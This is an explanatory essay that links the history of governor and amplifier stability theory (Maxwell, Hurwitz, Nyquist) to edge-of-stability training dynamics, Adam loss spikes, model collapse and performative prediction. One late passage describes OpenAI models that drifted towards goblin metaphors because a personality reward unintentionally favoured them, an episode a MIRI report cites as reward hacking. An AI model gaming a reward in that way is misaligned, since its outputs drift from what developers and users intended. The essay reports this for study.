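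One plant doesn't show that the theory changed turbine design generally, and it entered the textbooks slowly. Max Tolle's *Regelung der Kraftmaschinen* ("Regulation of Prime Movers", meaning engines and turbines) appeared in 1905. Bissell calls it one of the most influential books on the subject, but says Hurwitz's test was in the later editions. The second edition came out in 1909, so the test reached Tolle's readers at least fifteen years after Stodola published it.

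Nikolai Zhukovsky, the critic of Vyshnegradskii's approach, published a similar textbook in Russian in 1909. It stayed in circulation for a long time, and two editors revised it in 1933. Andronov, who later settled the dispute over dry friction, described Tolle's work as a compilation for teaching. That was hardly a fault in a textbook, because engineers who did not read mathematical journals were more likely to come across Hurwitz's test in a compilation than anywhere else.

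### Governors without the theory

Many governors worked well anyway. Bissell writes that by 1900 engineers could choose from effective governors of various sizes and types, and had several graphical methods for designing them. These methods dealt only with steady running.

One such diagram plots the inward force on a governor's ball against the ball's distance r from the spindle. A ball of mass m needs an inward force of mω²r to circle at angular speed ω, so the slope of a straight line from the origin to any point on the curve is mω². If a spring pulls a 2-kilogram ball inwards with 200 newtons at 10 centimetres and 264 newtons at 12, the balancing speed is about 5% higher at the outer position. A designer can read this offset directly from the diagram.

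The diagram includes neither the flywheel nor the damping. Two engines with the same diagram could therefore behave differently, and if one hunted, its builder had to fix it by trial and error.

Inventors in newer fields worked in much the same way. In 1914 Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence demonstrated an aircraft stabiliser in Paris that responded to how fast an error was changing as well as to its size. Sperry included this feature by intuition rather than from theory. Nicolas Minorsky did analyse automatic ship steering mathematically in 1922, and recommended combining three corrections, proportional to the error, its rate of change and its accumulated total. His work did not circulate widely.

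Factories were using controllers with these three corrections by the end of the 1930s. Bennett (1993) writes in *Development of the PID controller* that users had no established way to choose the three settings, which led the Taylor Instrument Companies to investigate. Their engineers John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a recipe in 1942 that requires no equations. The operator raises the gain until the process oscillates steadily and then, if the controller uses only the proportional correction, halves the gain.

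### Black's amplifier

The theory advanced next in telephony. A long telephone line weakens the signal, so AT&T placed amplifiers along it. Each amplifier's vacuum tubes distorted the signal slightly, and the distortion built up. In an example from Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier*, distortion of 1% in one amplifier becomes roughly 75% after a hundred in series.

Harold Black worked on this problem at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research organisation. He first tried to isolate the distortion and subtract it. IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past* describes this method as fairly successful in the laboratory but too complicated for commercial use, because it needed frequent adjustment. As Kline recounts in *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*, Black thought of another method on 2 August 1927 while crossing the Hudson River by ferry to work, and wrote it down on a blank page of his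 newspaper. He would build an amplifier with far more amplification than the line needed and feed part of its output back to oppose the input.

Let μ be the amplification without feedback and β the fraction of the output that returns. With feedback, the amplification is

μ/(1 + μβ).

If μ is 10,000 and β is 0.01, this comes to 99.0. If the tubes age and μ falls by half, the result drops only to 98.0. Like Maxwell's moderators, the amplifier reduces an error without removing it. The product μβ, which is 100 before the tubes age, is the loop gain, the ratio of a signal's size after one trip round the loop to its size at the start.

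Black's *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (1934) described amplifiers that gave up 40 decibels of amplification in this way, a factor of 100 in voltage. When the supply rose from 240 to 260 volts, their amplification changed by less than 0.01 decibels, or about 0.1%, where a conventional amplifier's would have changed by about 8%. Distortion fell by a factor of 100. At Morristown, New Jersey, Bell engineers ran seventy of the amplifiers in series and found the results highly satisfactory.

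Black applied for a patent in 1928 with 126 claims. The examiners objected to many of them, apparently because the idea contradicted accepted theory, and did not grant the patent until December 1937.

The feedback could also make the amplifier oscillate on its own, which telephone engineers called "singing". A wave takes time to pass through the tubes and circuits. At a frequency where this lag is half a cycle, the returning wave reinforces the input it should oppose. Black found that singing usually occurred outside the range of frequencies the amplifier was meant to carry, so a designer had to control the lag far above and below that range.

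Black at first suspected that an amplifier would sing whenever a wave of some frequency came back exactly in step with the original and at least as large. His experiments suggested that this condition was incomplete, and he took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist. Kline dates Nyquist's involvement to May 1928 and adds that Nyquist thought Black's design rule was too strict.

### Nyquist's criterion

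Nyquist's *Regeneration Theory* (1932) includes the example of a loop that reverses a signal and passes it through four identical, slow-responding circuits. In suitable units, each circuit multiplies the amplitude of a wave of angular frequency ω by 1/√(1 + ω²) and delays the wave by the angle whose tangent is ω. The table shows the effect of one trip round the loop on waves of different frequencies, for two values of the loop gain at very low frequencies.

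| Angular frequency | Delay in the four circuits | Returning size, loop gain 2 | Returning size, loop gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2 | 5 |
| 0.41 | 90° | 1.46 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 180° | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2.41 | 270° | 0.04 | 0.11 |

At a frequency of 1, the circuits delay the wave by half a cycle. The reversal adds the other half, so the wave comes back in step with the original. It comes back at half its original size and fades if the loop gain is 2, but comes back 25% larger if the loop gain is 5.

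Nyquist drew each returning wave as a point in the complex plane. Its distance from zero is the wave's size, and its direction is the total shift, including the reversal. With a loop gain of 2, the points form a curve that starts at −2, passes above zero, crosses the horizontal axis at 0.5 and spirals in to zero. The curve and its mirror image across the horizontal axis make a closed figure. Nyquist's rule is that the system is stable if the point 1 lies completely outside this figure, and unstable otherwise.

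The number of times the figure goes round the point 1 equals the number of growing components in a disturbance. This follows from a theorem of Cauchy's that Routh had also used. With a loop gain of 5, the figure goes round twice. The characteristic equation, (n + 1)⁴ + 5 = 0, likewise has two roots with positive real parts, 0.06 ± 1.06i.

The curve also shows how close a stable loop is to singing. With a loop gain of 2, the curve crosses the axis at 0.5, so the gain can double before the curve reaches the point 1. This factor of 2, or 6 decibels, is the gain margin. Ziegler and Nichols's recipe for a proportional controller leaves the same margin.

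A second measure, the phase margin, is the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In the same loop, a wave with a frequency of 0.64 comes back at its original size after the circuits delay it by 131 degrees. Another 49 degrees would bring it into step, so the loop can tolerate an extra fixed delay of about 1.3 units of time. Routh's test can handle such a delay only approximately, but on Nyquist's diagram it rotates each point of the curve. Hendrik Bode, also at Bell Laboratories, introduced both margins and redrew the diagram with the critical point at −1, where engineers now put it.

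Black's first guess fails for some loops. Take a loop with the characteristic equation

n³ + (0.3 + K)n² + (0.03 + 2K)n + 0.001 + K = 0,

where K sets the gain. By Maxwell's condition for a cubic, it is stable when K is below 0.025, unstable between 0.025 and 0.16, and stable again above 0.16. With K at 0.32, waves of two different frequencies come back exactly in step, one twice and the other nearly 13 times as large as before, but every disturbance still dies away. The curve crosses the axis to the right of the point 1 at both frequencies without enclosing the point.

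Nyquist argued that a wave that doubles on every trip round the loop need not grow without limit. The expectation that it must comes from following a steady wave and ignoring how the wave builds up after it starts. Too little gain can make such a loop unstable, which is awkward for anyone used to governors. If ageing tubes cut the gain K from 0.32 to 0.1, the loop starts to sing.

### Stability from a measured curve

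An engineer can obtain Nyquist's curve without knowing the system's equations. The engineer opens the loop, feeds in a steady tone, waits for the response to settle, and records the size and delay of what comes back. Repeating this at other frequencies gives the curve. As long as the system is stable with the loop open, it won't oscillate on its own during the measurements, and the engineer can use the curve to predict whether it will oscillate with the loop closed.

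Black published measured curves for two amplifiers, one stable and one unstable. *Regeneration Theory and Experiment* (1934), a follow-up from Bell Laboratories, pointed out that the criterion was not restricted to particular amplifiers or circuits.

An amplifier can have an even longer characteristic equation than Stodola's turbine because every wire and tube adds a little unintended capacitance. The measured curve already includes this capacitance. It also shows which frequencies cause instability, so a designer can adjust the circuit's response at those frequencies. Åström (1993), in *Nyquist's Contributions to Control and Communication*, says that this approach replaced trial and error.

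Nyquist's criterion can give the wrong answer if the measurements stop at too low a frequency. In another of his examples, the returning wave is in step and three times its original size at low frequencies, and shrinks towards 1.5 times as the frequency rises. The curve measured over this range does not enclose the point 1, which wrongly suggests that the loop is stable. In any real circuit the wave must shrink to nothing at still higher frequencies, so the complete curve continues to zero and encloses the point, and the loop is unstable. The criterion also assumes a linear system, so it does not rule out hidden oscillations like those Kuznetsov found in Vyshnegradskii's governor with a servo motor.

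Engineers eventually applied the method to machines unrelated to telephony. Åström traces its spread to the Swedish firm ASEA, where Aage Garde and Erik Persson described an automatic depth control for submarines in 1960. In *Automatic Control Emerges*, Åström quotes Persson's recollection that solving the characteristic equation on a mechanical calculator, as was done earlier, "was itself an ordeal".

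### The birth of control theory

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. He took the name from the Greek word for steersman, which is also the source, through Latin, of "governor". He chose it partly to acknowledge Maxwell's paper, which he called the first significant one on feedback mechanisms.

Maxwell's paper was eighty years old when Wiener paid tribute to it, and its present fame dates largely from that tribute. It had not been entirely forgotten, because Routh included Maxwell's third-degree problem in his own book. But Nyquist did not cite Maxwell, Routh or Hurwitz in 1932. His closest reference was to the physics treatise by Maxwell's friend William Thomson and Peter Guthrie Tait.

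Airy analysed the instability of telescope drives in 1840, before Maxwell's paper on governors. Maxwell has the stronger claim on method, because he looked for a test that would cover any governor, while Airy studied one kind of machine. The University of Cambridge now credits Maxwell's paper with the "birth of control theory". Nasir (2026), in *The people behind feedback and machines*, likewise writes that the analysis of feedback began with Maxwell, but Airy's earlier work makes this wrong on dates.

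Vyshnegradskii has a better claim than Maxwell to have founded the engineering theory, because he produced design rules for steam engines. His work led, through Stodola, to Hurwitz's test and Tolle's later editions, and none of these steps depended on Maxwell. If Maxwell had never written about governors, engineers on the Continent would probably have had the same test at about the same time, but Routh might not have written his essay, since Maxwell helped to set its subject.

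The case for the engineers of the 1930s and 1940s is that nobody before them had a general theory of control. Åström asks why people did not notice the similarities between governors, autopilots and amplifiers until 1940. Part of the answer is that the engineers who worked on them belonged to separate professions. In 1934 Harold Hazen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a theory of servomechanisms, which are feedback systems that make a machine follow a command. He seems to have known of Nyquist's work, but Bissell finds no sign that he saw how closely a servomechanism resembles a feedback amplifier. In 1937 the German engineer Winfried Oppelt compared flight control with the control of pressure and temperature, but he published in an aeronautical journal and engineers in other fields did not hear of his work.

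The Second World War brought these groups together. Aiming an anti-aircraft gun by hand could take fourteen operators, and automating the job required radar, electronics, motors and mathematics in one loop. The engineers who worked on it combined linearisation and the Routh–Hurwitz test, which came from mechanical engineering, with the methods of Nyquist and Bode. By 1960, according to Åström, there were at least 36 textbooks on automatic control in 14 countries.

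Maxwell was the first to pose the stability of governors as a general mathematical problem, and Wiener's tribute is fair on that point. But "birth" is an overstatement if it suggests that later control theory descended from Maxwell's paper. Nyquist's criterion came from telephony, most engineers who learned Hurwitz's test did so thanks to the work of Vyshnegradskii and Stodola, and control engineering became a separate field only in the 1940s.

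## Neural network training at the limit of stability

Training a neural network is a feedback loop with a stability limit much like a governor's. The network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent, the basic training method, calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This changes the slope, which determines the next correction.

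### Step size and curvature

Suppose first that the network has only one weight. Near a minimum of the loss, the slope is proportional to the weight's error, its distance from the minimum. The constant of proportionality is the curvature, λ. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size η, so an error e becomes

(1 − ηλ)e.

The product ηλ is the gain, and as in the stepwise governor without lag, errors shrink only if the gain is between 0 and 2. The curvature must therefore be positive and below 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so the error alternates in sign and shrinks, while at 210 the multiplier is −1.1 and the oscillations grow.

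With many weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20 in one direction and 1 in another. The table shows how much of an error remains after ten steps.

| Step size | Limit on curvature | Error left where curvature is 20 | Error left where curvature is 1 |
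|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | 11% | 39% |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | 619% | 31% |

The larger step size works faster in the gentle direction but is unstable in the steep one. The largest curvature in any direction, which researchers call the sharpness, therefore sets the limit for the whole network. (A direction of negative curvature causes runaway at any step size, but the loss falls as the weights move away, so this usually helps.)

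### Sharpness rises to the limit

The traditional advice was to keep the sharpness below 2/η so that the loss would fall at every step. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness does not stay below this limit when networks are trained at practical step sizes. They trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and used every image at every step to rule out effects of random sampling.

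With a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose throughout, but training finished before it reached 600. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200. The weights then swung more and more widely along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. If the curvature had been constant, the swings would have kept growing forever. Instead, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises.

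In another run, the researchers let the sharpness settle near 200 and then cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped at the new limit of 300. They saw the same pattern in many kinds of network, including a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Training with smaller steps can take far longer, so developers don't simply reduce the step size to stay below the stability limit. When VGG, a standard image network, was trained with very small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit would have required a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, while training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps. The sharpness limit at 0.16 is 12.5, so the larger steps also kept the network out of the sharply curved regions that the small steps led into.

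Unlike an engine's gain, which stays where the builder set it, a network's gain rises during training until it reaches the limit of stability. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report proofs that this happens in simplified linear networks, but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

The precise limit also applies only when each step uses all the examples, and developers almost always use a small random batch. Larger steps still lead to lower sharpness with small batches, but Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness does not always settle, and nobody can calculate its level from the step size alone.

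### Why the swings stay bounded

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why training at the limit of stability does not diverge. The loss is like a valley that narrows in the direction of descent, and the weights swing from one wall to the other. At a given sideways distance from the valley floor, the walls are higher where the valley is narrower, so the loss on either wall also slopes down towards the wider part. The sideways pushes cancel from one step to the next, but the pushes towards the wider part add up, so the swinging reduces the sharpness.

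Let x be the displacement across the valley and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In the simplest version, each step changes them to

−(1 + ηy)x and y + η(α − βx²/2).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the swings lower it. While x is small, the sharpness rises past the limit. The swings then grow, and once βx²/2 exceeds α, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again.

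The two effects balance when y is zero and x² is 2α/β. Close to that balance, with time measured in units of 1/η steps, the characteristic equation is n² + 2α = 0. An undamped engine with integral action has an equation of the same form, for a similar reason: the sharpness keeps changing as long as the swings are the wrong size. In this version the cycles never fade, and swings that start small overshoot by a large amount. For example, swings that begin at a hundredth of their balanced size peak at about 3.4 times their balanced size.

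In Damian and colleagues' experiments, the cycles settled after a few rounds, so a real network has some damping that the simple equations omit. Their analysis covers one unstable direction, and when several reached the limit together, the motion was much more chaotic.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues dealt with this case in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) by averaging out the swings. Their central flow is a smooth path that descends the loss with an added penalty on sharpness, just strong enough to keep the sharpness from passing 2/η. The average training loss is then the loss on the smooth path plus the mean squared size of the swings divided by η. The loss on the smooth path never rises, but the second term grows and shrinks with the swings, which explains why the training loss falls unevenly.

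The central flow closely predicted the loss, the weights and the size of the swings in six types of network. The networks were all small because the calculation takes a lot of computing power. The flow was less accurate at large step sizes and after very large spikes in the slope.

The derivation of the central flow assumes that the sharpness stops at the limit, so the flow cannot serve as a stability criterion. With very large steps, real training sometimes diverges halfway through, which the central flow never does. Damian and colleagues also leave open exactly which losses and step sizes allow self-stabilisation. Neither theory gives a developer a test for a training run comparable to Routh's table, which lets an engineer reject a governor before anyone builds it.

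Vyshnegradskii's governor with a servo motor could recover from small disturbances but not from some large ones. In neural network training at the limit of stability, by contrast, small swings grow and larger ones shrink, at least up to a size that nobody can yet calculate in general.

### The lag in Adam

Developers train many large models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes, calculated from a running average of their squares. Adam also uses momentum, which means it moves along an average of recent slopes. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), momentum raises the stability limit by a factor of (1 + m)/(1 − m), where m is the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step. With the usual m of 0.9, the limit is 19 times as high, which may be one reason Adam is so forgiving.

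The running average of squares creates a second feedback loop, which acts on the gain. In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Fong and Yang (2026) show that this loop pushes training towards the limit from both sides. While training is stable, the slopes shrink, so the average falls and the steps get larger. Eventually the steps are too large, the weights overshoot and the slopes grow, which raises the average and shortens the steps again. This happens even with constant curvature, under which plain gradient descent would never reach the limit. In networks as large as GPT-2 medium, an early language model, they found that successive slopes repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected when the multiplier is close to −1.

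An average takes time to change, so this loop has a lag. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that the lag causes loss spikes, in which the loss suddenly jumps and then usually recovers. They ran Adam on a loss with a constant curvature of 1, keeping 99% of the old average of squares at each step. Training crossed the stability limit at step 782 and the slopes began to grow, but the average kept falling until step 845. Over that period, Adam lengthened its steps by about 37% when it should have been shortening them. When they kept only 50% of the old average and also reduced the momentum, they saw small, steady oscillations instead of spikes.

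By default, Adam keeps 99.9% of the old average at each step, so the average reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Bai and colleagues trained a language model with 187 million weights and found that keeping less of the old average made spikes less frequent. Many developers of large models had already lowered the setting to 95%, so that the average reflects about the last twenty steps.

These two papers describe the same feedback loop, in which the gain stays near the limit if the average responds quickly and overshoots if the average responds slowly. Both also conclude that sharpness alone is a poor warning of instability, because it can stay above the limit harmlessly as long as the slope does not point in the sharpest direction. The curvature along the slope is therefore a better guide.

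Researchers have to extend the theory whenever developers change their training methods. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies a newer optimiser, Muon, and notes that earlier work on adaptive methods covered only those that rescale each weight separately, as Adam does.

### Remedies and spikes in large runs

Developers used several remedies, including warm-up, before anyone had explained why they worked. Warm-up starts training with a small step size and raises it gradually. Damian and colleagues suggest that each small increase puts the network slightly over the limit, and the resulting swings lower the sharpness enough to make the next increase safe. A large step size at the start could make the weights diverge before the sharpness could fall.

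Gradient clipping shortens the gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit. Like the stops on a steam valve, it limits large swings but does not change the gain for small ones. If a spike occurs anyway, developers often return to an earlier saved copy of the model and skip the data that came just before the spike.

None of these is a complete cure. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) used both warm-up and clipping and still produced spikes at deliberately high step sizes. Skipping the data only postponed the next spike. Much smaller steps prevented spikes in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) but slowed training and left a higher final loss.

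Spikes remain common in the largest runs. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, found that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found only 52% in that period for a comparable model with 32 billion parameters, not much more than the 40% expected if spikes were equally likely at any time. The overall size of the slope was a poor predictor of the spikes.

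*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes spikes in training at the scale of a trillion parameters. Going back to a saved copy helped only until the spikes returned. The developers found that it helped to stop updating the main network in step with the part of the model that decides which sections of the network handle each input. Their system did this temporarily whenever it detected a spike. They also capped some of the numbers inside the network.

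Not every spike comes from crossing the stability limit. Chen and colleagues studied runs that looked healthy for most of training and then failed for good. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and only the differences between scores matter. Adam can make all the scores drift together, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But computers often store these numbers with only two or three significant digits. In one common format, 1 and 1.5 are distinct, but 300 and 300.5 both become 300. As the scores drift, rounding erases the differences between them, and the loss rises without recovering, which is closer to runaway than to hunting. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer prevented the failure, as did training that layer using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.

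Bai and colleagues note that measuring curvature takes a lot of computation in models much larger than 200 million parameters. This makes it hard to tell how many of the spikes in the largest runs come from the lag in Adam, and how many from rounding or other causes.

### A stable run and a good model

The theory covers whether and how training converges, but gives very little information about what the trained model will do. The step size does affect which solution training reaches. In one standard test, Damian and colleagues found that larger steps gave better results on new examples. But the central flow treats the loss as a black box, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how the penalty on sharpness changes what a network learns.

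If someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training images, and also swaps the starting weights that lead to those two outputs, every training step has the same loss, sharpness and swings as before. Training converges just as well, but the finished network labels as "dog" every cat it would otherwise have recognised.

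## Loops through a model's own outputs and its users

A finished model can influence what later models learn, because people publish its text, act on its predictions and rate its answers, and developers may train the next model on the resulting data. A model with fixed weights can also be part of a loop if it keeps revising its output in response to the results.

### Copies of copies

The effect of training on model output is easiest to see in a normal distribution, which has only a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We can draw 100 samples from one, fit a new distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable), draw 100 samples from the new distribution, and so on. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance fitted to n samples is, on average, (n − 1)/n of the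 variance of the distribution they came from. With 100 samples, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 generations about 37% of the original is left (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but almost every run still collapses because random rises and falls multiply and so do not cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the original variance. A typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000, while extremely rare runs with enormous variances keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore warns against judging the loop by its average, which describes infinitely many repetitions of the whole training sequence, when in practice there may be only a few.

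The lag in this loop is one generation. Each model's sampling errors become part of the next model's data, where nothing marks them as errors, so the loop does not correct them. The resulting collapse can be very slow, however. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations before the variance vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. They also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. In that model, a word that appeared 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of still appearing after 100 generations. A word that appeared once has a 37% chance of being absent from the first synthetic copy, and once it is gone it can't come back.

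Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one model pollute the training set of the next. Rare events disappear first, and later the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data. In their main experiment, they trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on a standard set of articles, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models predicted the real articles less well, but keeping a random 10% of the original text in the training data made the decline minor.

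Beam search was a cause as well as finite sampling. The models generated their continuations with this method, which searches for highly probable text, so they would have tended to drop unusual phrasing however much text they produced.

### Replacing the data or keeping it

In most of these experiments, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulate instead, and calculated how this changes the error in linear regression. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of noise, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times the first model's. If developers keep all the data, the newest batch in generation i is only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds 1/i² as much. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds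 π²/6, the expected squared error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's.

| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic dataset | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the middle column, the training set is as large as in the last column, but the latest model generated all of it. The error still grows without limit, though slowly, so the extra quantity of data is not what bounds the error in the last column.

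In control terms, accumulating data lowers the loop's gain with each generation but does not correct anything, because the first model's error stays in the data permanently.

The researchers tested the idea on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the data made each generation worse, while accumulating it gave equal or better results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment came from outside the loop but not from people. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

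Fresh outside data correct errors. If 10 of the 100 samples in the first example come from the original distribution in every generation, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen at all, and another called it evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

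Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the catastrophic scenarios mostly assume that developers discard all their old data, which does not happen in practice, but they considered the loss of rare data a real threat. The remaining dispute is over how much human data is needed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that enough human data prevents collapse, but notes evidence that small fixed proportions do not, and it treats the amount required as an open question.

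### Noise that repeats itself

These theories assume that each generation's sampling errors are independent. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that an ordinary software setting violates this assumption and makes collapse much faster.

They generated text with vLLM, a program for running language models. It gives every candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, a random number and chooses the candidate with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a user sets one random seed for a batch of requests, every request gets the same random numbers, and reusing the seed repeats them in the next generation.

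Suppose a word has a probability of 20% and its draw is 0.1, where the average draw is 1. Its chance of winning is then e^(−0.1 × 0.8/0.2), or 67%. If the next model learns to use the word 67% of the time, the same draw raises that chance to 95%, and to 99.5% one generation later. If the word's draw is 1 instead, its chance falls from 20% to below 2% in the first generation.

When StableLM-2-1.6B used the same seed for every request and generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% in three generations, and a single phrase appeared in nearly every output. Changing the seed in each generation kept the share at about 95%, and giving each request its own seed kept it above 99%. With independent seeds, five of the eight models tested drifted only slowly. The other three became incoherent even though their wording stayed varied, so reused seeds do not explain every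 failure. Liu and Han also found the shared-seed setting in the published code of an earlier study of model collapse, and the expected duplicates in its data. Some of the rapid collapse reported in the literature may therefore have come from the sampler.

They call the effect resonance, after soldiers who brought down a bridge by marching in step. But the effect is runaway growth, because the favoured phrase only becomes more common and doesn't swing back and forth as the bridge did.

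OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar loop in the company's own models. OpenAI had trained them to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, and the reward for this personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The models used these metaphors more, some of their outputs went into the training data, and later models used them more still. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 80 times as often as other responses.

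The lag here was one model release. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, cites the episode as an example of the more complex feedback loops in recent training. OpenAI's account does not show how much of the growth came from the reused outputs and how much from the reward, since both were present until the company intervened.

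### Retraining on a world the model has changed

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Researchers call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict. When the bank retrains its model on the new loans, the data include the old model's effects. The lag in this feedback loop is the time between one retraining and the next.

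Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found a condition under which repeated retraining settles:

ε < γ/β.

The symbol ε denotes the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured by how far probability must be shifted to turn the old distribution into the new one. The loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change.

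The condition follows from tracing a change once round the loop. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. For a loss with curvature γ, the two retrained models then differ by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, every retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point, the model that retraining leaves unchanged. The ratio is a worst-case loop gain, so retraining may still settle when the ratio exceeds 1, but the researchers constructed examples in which retraining does not settle.

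The stable point need not be the best one. In their example, a coin lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is its natural bias and ½ + θ is the model's prediction. (For half of the coins, the bias and the prediction lean towards tails by the same amounts.) Each retraining sets θ to μ + εθ, so θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), but the squared error is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ at 0.1 and ε at 0.3, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 64.3%, which matches how often heads comes up. The best model predicts 75%, but heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its overconfidence makes the coin more predictable, and its average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model. Retraining the best model would move it back toward the stable one and increase its error.

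"Best" here means only the lowest prediction error. A bank's stable model could be perfectly accurate about defaults that its own interest rates caused.

The condition also excludes most of today's models, because it requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, which the loss of a neural network generally does not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaced this requirement with a stricter assumption about how the data respond to the model's predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, restates the original result and warns that the guarantee no longer holds if any one assumption fails.

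### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Borrowers who default because of a high interest rate confirm the bank's forecast. Drivers who avoid a predicted traffic jam do the opposite. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, covers both with a simple rule. Suppose each unit of prediction changes the average outcome by r units, so that r is positive for self-fulfilling predictions and negative for self-defeating ones. Let δ be the strength of a penalty that the developer puts on large predictions. Each retraining then multiplies the model's distance from its fixed point by

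r/(1 + δ).

As with the stepwise governor, retraining settles if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, and the predictions alternate if it is negative.

Suppose a road would have a 20-minute delay if nobody saw a forecast, and each minute of delay that a traffic app predicts diverts enough drivers to shorten the actual delay by 1.2 minutes. If the app forecasts 10 minutes, the delay is 8. The app retrains and forecasts 8, so more drivers take the road and the delay is 10.4.

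| Method | First forecast | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 10 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 11.0 | none |
| Penalty with δ = 1 | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.25 |
| Averaging with the old forecast | 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The forecasts in the first row keep oscillating, which in a governor is called hunting. The penalty in the second row stops the oscillation but leaves an offset, because a forecast of 6.25 minutes produces an actual delay of 12.5 minutes. Averaging each new forecast with the old one halves the gain, and the forecast settles at a value that matches the actual delay.

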